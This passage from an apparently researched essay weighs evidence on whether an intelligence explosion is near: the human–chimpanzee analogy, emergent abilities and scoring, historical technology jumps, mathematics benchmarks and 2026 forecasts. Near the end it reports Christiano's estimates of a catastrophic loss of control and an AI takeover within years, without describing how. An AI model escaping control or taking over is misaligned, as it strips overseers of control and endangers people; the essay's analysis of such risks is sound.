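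A nuclear reactor has a similar threshold. When Enrico Fermi's team started the first one in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the output doubled every two minutes. If that average had been slightly below 1, the output would have levelled off. Yudkowsky uses the reactor only to explain the idea, but human culture may have a real threshold of this kind. AI research may have one too. Estimates of how much each improvement contributes to the next are better evidence about where it lies than anything we know about apes.

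The evidence for a sudden jump is weaker, because "sudden" depends on the clock. In the debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that people went from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI within 10,000 years, an eyeblink in evolution. In AI development, he thought, the equivalent might be a month. He doesn't give a calculation, but we can try one by shrinking the 6 million years since our split from chimpanzees to the 70 years since AI research began:

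| When the human leap began | Years ago | Equivalent in AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | 10,000 | About six weeks |
| Early members of our species | 160,000 | Nearly two years |
| Hand axes | 1.8 million | 21 years |

Each starting point is defensible, and the results range from a few weeks to a generation. There is also no good reason to think that AI development should follow the same proportions as human evolution. Unlike evolution, AI companies measure their progress and change course when something works, which could make a jump either faster or easier to predict. The human case makes a jump in AI more plausible, but it is equally compatible with a rise that takes decades.

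The gap between humans and chimpanzees tells us almost nothing about whether a jump is near. To get a date from it, we would have to know which stage of human evolution today's AI corresponds to, and no stage fits. In 2021, Yudkowsky considered GPT-3 less intelligent and less deeply general than a chimpanzee, although GPT-3 could write paragraphs and chimpanzees can't. The abilities of current systems are just as uneven.

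In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky wrote that if engineers took 80 years to build an AI equivalent to *Homo erectus*, he would be astonished if they needed another 90 to reach our level. This would help us forecast if we could recognise such an AI, but he allowed that a machine might match *Homo erectus* at most tasks by methods that lead no further. He also listed the date of an intelligence explosion among the things we probably can't know. Good had made a similar argument in 1962 with his example of a baby Newton. Chimpanzees were as different from people in 1962 as they are now, so the comparison can't tell us whether to expect an explosion in 2027 or 2057.

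## Have small changes produced sudden jumps in AI so far?

AI's own history is a more direct test of Yudkowsky's idea than the comparison with apes. Developers have built the same kind of language model at many sizes and scored each one, so we can see whether abilities appear gradually as the models get larger.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, reported that some abilities don't improve gradually as models get larger. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. Typically, several models of increasing size do no better than guessing, and then the next size up does far better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and some coding tasks as examples. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

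This looks like a smaller version of the step from ape to human, because the design stays the same and only the size changes. But the change is small only in design, since the next size up may need ten times as much compute.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored answers. If a test gives a point only for a perfect answer, a model that improves steadily scores nothing until it gets an answer exactly right. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), most of the curves became smooth when the three researchers replotted the results with measures that give partial credit. They accepted that some jumps might be real.

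### Fifty steps in a row

Suppose a task takes 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. If mistakes are independent, a model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time finishes the task about 0.5 per cent of the time (0.9⁵⁰). At 99 per cent per step, it succeeds about 60 per cent of the time.

| Accuracy per step | Success on a 5-step task | Success on a 50-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 0.001% |
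| 90% | 59% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 60.5% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% |

When a model's accuracy on single steps rises from 80 to 90 per cent, its error rate halves, but a test of only the long task would show almost no progress. Researchers could have predicted the whole column by testing single steps.

The jump still matters to anyone who needs the long task done, because a system that succeeds once in 200 attempts is of little use. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the dispute is about both the mathematics of scoring and whether a score reflects mastery of the task. Schaeffer and his co-authors showed that many jumps are predictable in principle, but not that they are harmless or unimportant.

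By the same arithmetic, a modest new skill can have a large effect. If a model with 90 per cent accuracy learns to notice and fix half of its mistakes, its effective accuracy rises to 95 per cent and its success rate on the long task rises 15-fold.

### Jumps that survive better scoring

Later researchers found some jumps that partial credit doesn't remove. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) describes tests on models at different stages of training. The researchers scored multiple-choice exams by the probability that a model gave to the right option, which can rise even by small amounts. That probability still began to rise only once the model's training loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, had fallen below a certain level. Developers can measure the loss during training, but they can't know the threshold for a new ability until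 some model has crossed it.

Chance in training can also determine whether a model learns a skill. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained models to add numbers and varied only the random seed, which sets the random choices made during training. The models' scores fell into two clusters instead of spreading evenly from bad to good, even when they were measured on a continuous scale rather than as pass or fail.

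Some skills appear suddenly, but the evidence comes from single skills and exams, and some of it from very small models. A general system has thousands of skills, and if they appear at different times, its average score can rise smoothly. This may be why Epoch AI's public index has climbed steadily.

### Jumps in other technologies

The research group AI Impacts looked for sudden progress in the history of technology, to get a starting estimate for AI. It measured each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate happened at once. In its example, a measure has been rising by two units a year and is now at 600. Five years later it reaches 800. That gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so the measure is 95 years ahead of the trend.

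AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends. Twenty of them had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate, and there were 88 such jumps in all. Only 14 were both larger than 100 years and clearly outside the earlier trend. Ten events caused all 14, including the first transatlantic telegraph and the development of nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of earlier explosives in energy per unit of weight.

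On average, a trend had one of these large, clear jumps about once in 1,000 years, but the jumps accounted for 14 per cent of all progress. These figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to jump. Neither of the two AI trends they studied had a jump equal to even ten years of progress. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in an image-recognition contest. AlexNet, the network that made deep learning famous, won that contest in 2012, but the researchers had only two earlier years of data to compare its result with.

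Some of the jumps resemble the 50-step task. Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* that aeroplanes got faster year by year but couldn't set a speed record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles. When one managed it in 1919, it was already about four times as fast as the fastest ocean liner. Anyone following the range and speed of aeroplanes could have seen the jump coming.

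An accelerating curve can fit past data well without showing that a limit lies ahead. In another example from the survey, the size of the Royal Navy's largest ships grew along a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s, a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. About a decade before then, Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the *Great Eastern*, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It lost money, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about 40 years.

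### How far is it from a dull person to Einstein?

AI would be more likely to jump from below human level to far above it if the range of human intelligence were narrow. In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky places a mouse, a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein on a line of intelligence. The last two are close together, and the line continues far beyond Einstein. On this view, machines that matched a chimpanzee in 2030 and an ordinary person on 1 January 2040 might match Einstein the next day, according to Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017).

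Most of the cases that AI Impacts collected look nothing like that:

| Task | Range that AI crossed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than any human | about 49 years |
| Draughts (checkers) | Good amateur to world class | about 40 years |
| Go | Beginner to better than any human | more than 30 years |
| StarCraft, a video game | Beginner to high professional | about 20 years |
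| Recognising images | Untrained to trained person | 3 years |

The chess figure comes from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). It runs from 1957, when a program played at about a beginner's level, to 2006, when a program's rating first passed that of the best human. The starting date comes from a graph with no known source. The Go figure comes from Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). The figures for StarCraft and images come from a summary by AI Impacts (2020).

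Chess ratings also suggest that human ability varies widely. A beginner has a rating of about 800, an average player 1,500 and the best player ever 2,882, so the average player is much closer to the beginner than to the best. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* argues that this is normal for many mental tasks.

Yudkowsky's defenders can answer that board games are a special case, and AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* accepts that they may be. But it rejects his inference that if brains are similar, the engineering gap between them is small. Every generation inherits some harmful mutations, and breaking a random part of a machine can make it much worse, however hard the machine was to design. A brain-dead person's brain has much the same structure as a healthy one, but an AI that performed at a brain-dead person's level would not be nearly finished.

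Slate Star Codex considers whether the range of human intelligence may be huge because humans are so far beyond other animals. If so, AI improving at a steady pace would need a long time to cross it. But evolution would have covered an even greater distance in a few million years, which would suggest that intelligence is easy to scale up. A wide human range is therefore evidence against an overnight jump from the level of a dull human to that of a brilliant one, but not against an intelligence explosion.

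AI may not fit on a single scale of intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) argues that its abilities are too uneven for that, sometimes even within one subject. If so, AI will not pass the dull person and then Einstein on any particular day.

Years are also a poor measure of the distance, because they depend on how fast people add resources. If computers doubled in power every two years, they became about 24 million times as powerful in the time chess programs took to cross the human range. Training compute for AI has recently grown four- to five-fold a year, and at that rate the same increase takes 11 or 12 years. The two kinds of compute aren't strictly comparable, but faster spending alone could greatly shorten the time AI takes to cross the human range.

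### Mathematics in 14 months

Mathematics provides the best evidence that AI can now cross a threshold quickly. FrontierMath is a set of original problems with secret answers, written by expert mathematicians for Epoch AI. Its hardest group, Tier 4, contains research-level problems, some of which would take a specialist days. When Epoch released Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model, o4-mini, scored 6.3 per cent (Wolf, 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*). Other accounts put the best score at about 5 per cent.

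| Model | Version of Tier 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Original | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Original | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Corrected | 97.6% |

The middle scores come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Astra also solved the one problem no AI had yet solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The rise from the first score to the last took 14 months. Among the tests discussed so far, only ARC-AGI-3 scores rose faster, going from under 1 to over 60 per cent in six months.

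However, the last step in the table looks larger than it was. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven in June 2026. If all 19 had caused right answers to be marked wrong, someone who solved every problem correctly would have scored only 62 per cent on the original set. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised all models' scores and left the rankings broadly similar. The errors made the early scores too low, but they can't explain a rise from 6 to 97.6 per cent.

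OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has seen 28 of the 48 private problems in the original tier, with their solutions. That access probably doesn't explain the gains up to GPT-5.4 Pro, because that model solved 25 per cent of the problems OpenAI had seen and 55 per cent of those it hadn't. With so few problems, the difference could be due to chance.

In three years, AI went from failing at addition to solving famous problems, and the economics blog Noahpinion points out that nobody counts even that as an intelligence explosion.

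### Which of the new proofs have people checked?

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had solved ten problems in fields from geometry to cryptography. Unlike FrontierMath problems, these had no known answers. The tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost about $2,000. Mint's *OpenAI's unreleased Astra AI solves 10 maths problems researchers couldn't crack* reports that the model produced the mathematical arguments and people helped prepare the manuscripts.

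OpenAI also published a version of each proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. A Lean proof rules out gaps in the reasoning, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the announced result. Zvi made this point in August in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* and judged that the results looked good so far.

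He also notes that two earlier models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, later proved one of the ten results when people asked them to. The models had an advantage, since AI was already known to be able to solve the problem. Still, part of the apparent jump may have come from people finally asking the right questions rather than from a sudden improvement in the model.

The Navier–Stokes proof followed on 8 September. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims that the equations for the motion of fluids can break down in finite time, and includes a Lean version of the proof. Two days later, International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reported that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, had not accepted the proof and that nobody had verified it independently. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest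 problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that by 22 September, mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but found its 166 pages very hard to learn from. They had also been close to a solution, and Fields Medalist Martin Hairer said everyone had expected this Millennium problem to be solved next.

Announcements of successes don't show how often AI fails, and OpenAI said it had tried other major problems in August without success. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI models on 68 open problems chosen in advance, with the same budget of $300 per problem. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. Astra scored 3 per cent, or about two problems, and the others scored zero. Bloom had picked the problems for their interest and difficulty, so the result doesn't describe open problems in general. But it shows that a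 model that has saturated Tier 4 still can't solve most of these problems, at least at that price.

### One change or many?

Reasoning training is the best example of a single change with a large effect. Developers reinforce the kinds of reasoning that led a model to correct answers. The model can then try several approaches and catch some of its own mistakes, which helps most on tasks with many steps. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* reports that in mid-2024 language models could solve only the easiest problems in a group of mathematics competitions. A year later, the best reasoning models scored 85 to 88 per cent.

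But o4-mini was already a reasoning model when it scored 6.3 per cent on Tier 4, so the invention of reasoning training can't by itself explain the progress of the following 14 months. Developers also extended the training and improved the underlying models, and in November 2025 Epoch let models write up to ten times as much per problem. For the Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours, equivalent to one agent working nonstop for about a century. The published scores don't show how much each of these factors contributed.

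The fast cases thus came from many changes and much more compute, along with one method that made the compute far more useful. Grace found a similar pattern in other technologies. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a new family of superconductors appeared in the 1980s, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards.

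If automated researchers found another method as useful as reasoning training, it might also produce a modest jump at first, then a steeper trend. Companies would still need time to build the training tasks and buy the compute for it, though less time if it worked on chips they already had.

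## How soon do forecasters expect an intelligence explosion?

METR's report on Anthropic led several forecasters to move their dates earlier. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, responded within a week. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. This is AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

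In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) brought together Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of AI 2027, and Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind. Patel also spoke to Christiano, who once defended a gradual takeoff against Yudkowsky. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Christiano's odds. The table also includes Scott Alexander's forecast, from Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, and Patel's own, from his replies to critics. The older figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the forecasting site Metaculus and AI Impacts' 2023 survey of AI researchers.

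| Who | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | 10 November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | As above |
| Christiano | 16 November 2026 | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year | No slowdown |
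| Kokotajlo | 27 November 2026 | Explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | Above 50% before 2029 | None stated |
| Erdil | 27 November 2026 | The same explosion | About 20% before 2029 | None stated |
| Erdil | 27 November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | None stated |
| Patel | 24 November 2026 | Superintelligence | Expected by 2030 | None stated |
| Alexander | June 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 | None stated |
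| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 | None stated |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | None stated |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2047 | It happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2050 | It happens before 2100 |
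| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | AI able to do every human job | Median 2116 | No major disruption to science |

### Why the dates lie decades apart

Much of the gap comes from forecasting different events. AI that can take over AI research might still be bad at many jobs, so the event in the first row of the table could happen long before the one in the last. The two Metaculus questions differ in the same way, since the later one requires, among other things, a robot that can assemble a model car from instructions.

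The answers also seem to depend heavily on how the question is worded. When AI Impacts asked about machines that could do every task, instead of every job, better and more cheaply than people, the median answer was 2047. Jobs are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but they were 69 years apart.

Under the Forecasting Research Institute's demanding definition, a system that did brilliant AI research but was a mediocre family therapist would not qualify. But definitions can't explain the whole gap. Anyone who expected AI to take over AI research in 2027 and then improve explosively would also expect it to become an excellent therapist soon afterwards. A median of 2050 means that most of the panel doubts either that automated research is near or that an explosion would follow.

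The panel answered before GPT-6 Astra and METR's report were released, and such forecasts can change a lot. A forum discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030* cites an earlier survey in which superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, gave a median date of 2081 for a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Institute's superforecasters now give 2047, though the two surveys may have defined AGI differently.

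Dates also depend on whether forecasters are predicting when AI will be able to do a job or when it will actually be doing one. Alexander gives an even chance that AI would go from being able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs to doing half of them in less than ten years.

A single date also doesn't show how unsure each forecaster is. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gives forecasts for AI that automates coding. Eli Lifland's median was January 2030, but he gave a 10 per cent chance that it would come by June 2027 and a 10 per cent chance that it would come after October 2070. That range is about twice as wide as the gap between his median and the median of the Institute's experts. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord thinks transformative AI is probably a decade away, but he recommends planning for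 a wide range of dates.

### How the AI Futures Project reached 2027

The August forecasts were for the arrival of an "automated coder", meaning AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Assuming developers went as fast as was technically feasible, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and Brendan Halstead's was January 2029.

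Their favourite simple method is to extrapolate uplift. They subtract 1 from the uplift, so that no help counts as zero, and assume the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the present uplift in coding at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift from an automated coder at 20. The remainder has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

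The result is very sensitive to the first number. Kokotajlo used 2, partly because he thought employees probably overestimate their gains. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff had reported a coding uplift of about 4. If that was the true figure in August, the same calculation gives September 2027. October's informal polls gave a figure of 12 for work in general. If that also applied to coding, the calculation gives February 2027.

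METR's report provided a measure of the whole company's progress instead. Lifland and colleagues conclude from it that AI now makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. This fits METR's central figures, which imply that Anthropic is progressing at twice its old pace and would be progressing at about 1.2 times that pace without AI. Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive on the team, gave less than a 4 per cent chance of such a large effect by November. The AI 2027 scenario reaches an effect of that size five months after November.

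The team then tried several ways to get from this figure to a date for the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste (skill at choosing what to try) in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much of Anthropic's research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in uplift per point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
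| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Use Davidson's simple model of a software-only explosion | Sometime in 2027 |
| Run the full AI Futures model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold effect in November | February 2027 |

The first, second and fourth methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, so their dates could be too late. The last method's dates could be too early, because the team kept only the simulated histories in which AI was already speeding up research as much as METR's figures imply. AI advances unusually fast in those histories, so they reach the milestone early. When the team also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold in May, the dates became later.

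Several of the methods depend on the same company's figures, so their fairly close agreement is weaker support than it looks. METR's staff would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3-fold or 3-fold. If AI caused 80 per cent of the acceleration in each case, its own effect would be between 1.2-fold and 2.1-fold. At the low end, Anthropic would only now have reached the level that the slower version of the model assumes for May.

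When a measured result was very unlikely under a model, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues mostly blame the model, but they say their analysis of what went wrong is highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. They also warn that they published quickly and may have made mistakes, though they think these are very unlikely to change the main result. Outsiders can't check the measurement because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind it.

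The report still had a large effect on people who know the field well. Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027. thezvi thinks some people have overreacted. He puts the chance of such a system in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, but would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

### Erdil's case for a later date

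Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion in the next three years at 10 to 20 per cent. He and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether software alone could drive one. The stock of chips and real-world data would stay roughly fixed, so AI would have to keep finding better ways to use them until efficiency had risen by many orders of magnitude. Such gains might fit ten years of progress into six months, but Erdil does not think the evidence justifies much confidence that they would happen.

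The estimates of r don't resolve this doubt, because they don't show how long r would stay above 1. METR's result doesn't resolve it either, because Anthropic's compute kept growing throughout the period METR studied. Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and he expects weaknesses such as AI's need for huge amounts of data to disappear quickly after that.

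Erdil expects AI to improve quickly. He predicts that by next year it will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games store, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If both predictions come true but research still depends on people, that would fit his view better than Kokotajlo's.

Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts are closer than they used to be. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 dialogue, Kokotajlo expected AI to be able to do 99 per cent of fully remote jobs in 4 years, Cotra in 13 and Erdil in 40. That put Erdil's median at about 2063. Metacast's description of a later podcast, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, gives his date as 2045 or later and says he did not find an intelligence explosion plausible. The questions differ somewhat, but his date has come forward by about two decades while Kokotajlo's has hardly changed.

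### Christiano's change of mind

Christiano's estimates have risen a lot in a few months. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he gave a 4 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI within a year and 15 per cent within three. In the November interview, he said the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He also raised his estimate of the chance that AI progress would keep accelerating from 50 per cent to about two-thirds, though he had low confidence in the data.

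Christiano (2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*) said in the first of three Toronto lectures that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and some risk within 6 to 12 months. These figures aren't directly comparable to Kokotajlo's, because a takeover is a different event from an intelligence explosion. Christiano also said that he had no quantitative model behind them and that any number would be somebody's opinion.

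Besides METR's report, Christiano relies on two kinds of evidence. One is a Center for AI Safety test of freelance jobs that each take a person about ten hours. A year ago, AI completed fewer than 2 per cent of them acceptably, and he says it now completes about 40 per cent. This helps answer Naam's complaint that the best-known charts measure artificial tasks, although a freelance job usually comes with clearer instructions than a research problem.

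The other is mathematics, where he believes AI made more progress in October than the field had made in the previous decade. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he expects machine learning could see a similar surge. He grants that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on compute, the two differences that matter most for the comparison.

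### How earlier forecasts have turned out

Good predicted that an ultraintelligent machine would probably be built in the twentieth century, and he was wrong. Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030 has four years left. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029 and a singularity in 2045. People used to mock the 2029 date as too early, but the AI Futures Project now forecasts a superhuman AI researcher before then. Neither date has arrived, so we can say only that Kurzweil's timing looks more reasonable than it did.

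Company leaders have a mixed record. Amodei predicted that AI would write 90 per cent of code within three to six months. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, thezvi (2026) reports Amodei's claim that this came true at Anthropic, but still counts the prediction as clearly wrong. Anthropic also officially forecast "powerful AI" by early 2027, which is now months away. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* considered that timeline unlikely.

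AI 2027 is harder to grade because it was never presented as its team's median forecast. Kokotajlo's own median moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggested reading it as roughly an 80th-percentile scenario for speed. In its first grading, discussed on the blog Second Thoughts, the team found that progress was at 65 per cent of the predicted pace. That figure mostly reflected test scores and data-centre construction, while uplift was only 17 per cent of the predicted level. The leading AI companies' revenue was behind the prediction at first but later overtook it.

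In August, the team estimated that overall progress was running at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, an event that AI 2027 placed two years away would take 27 to 34 months. AI's effect on research had lagged furthest behind the scenario, but in November it came out ahead. AI may have improved that much, though METR also used better data than the team had before. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds the scenario far too optimistic about the length of real research tasks that AI can complete.

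People who expected slow progress have made large errors too. Alexander's review of an older forecast by Cotra, quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, found that she predicted spending and the price of computing well but assumed that algorithms would improve by 30 per cent a year, when the actual figure was about 200 per cent. Over five years, algorithms become 3.7 times as efficient at the first rate and 243 times as efficient at the second. Christiano says his most obvious mistake was that AI moved "way faster" than he anticipated. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that, judging by recent test results, the median expert it surveyed substantially underestimates progress.

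Forecasters who expect a late intelligence explosion have mostly been wrong about how fast models and their test scores would improve. Those who expect an early one have more often been wrong about how soon that improvement would change how people work, though not about revenue. An intelligence explosion depends on both, so neither side's record is a good reason to ignore the other's dates.

### What a slowdown would do to the dates

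The AI Futures Project's forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Suppose the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is 60 per cent without a slowdown, and there is a 30 per cent chance of a slowdown strong enough to delay it until 2028 or later. The overall chance is then 42 per cent, so a headline that gives only the 60 per cent figure overstates the forecaster's estimate.

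Some of the people who expect an intelligence explosion soonest are also trying to delay it. Christiano wants companies to pause research on better algorithms until their security and safety work catches up, and Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed Amodei's call for a voluntary slowdown, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, Amodei has since set out what he thinks legislation should include, and OpenAI has suggested tracking and pacing progress by measuring how well its models predict text.

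If companies or governments held AI back, 2027 could pass without a superhuman AI researcher even if the argument for an explosion was correct. A pause on training large models would leave people free to build chips and look for better algorithms, so progress might be unusually fast after the pause. Limits on chips or research would probably cause a longer delay.

Even without a slowdown, one missed date would be weak evidence against a forecaster. As thezvi points out in *AI #194*, events should come later than a well-calibrated forecaster's median about half the time. Suppose someone finds Kokotajlo and Erdil equally credible today, and assumes they put the chance of an explosion before 2029 at 50 and 20 per cent respectively. That person should then put about 71 per cent on Kokotajlo's view if the explosion happens by then, and about 62 per cent on Erdil's if it doesn't. If there were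 a deliberate pause, even that small shift towards Erdil would be unjustified, because both men would expect no explosion.
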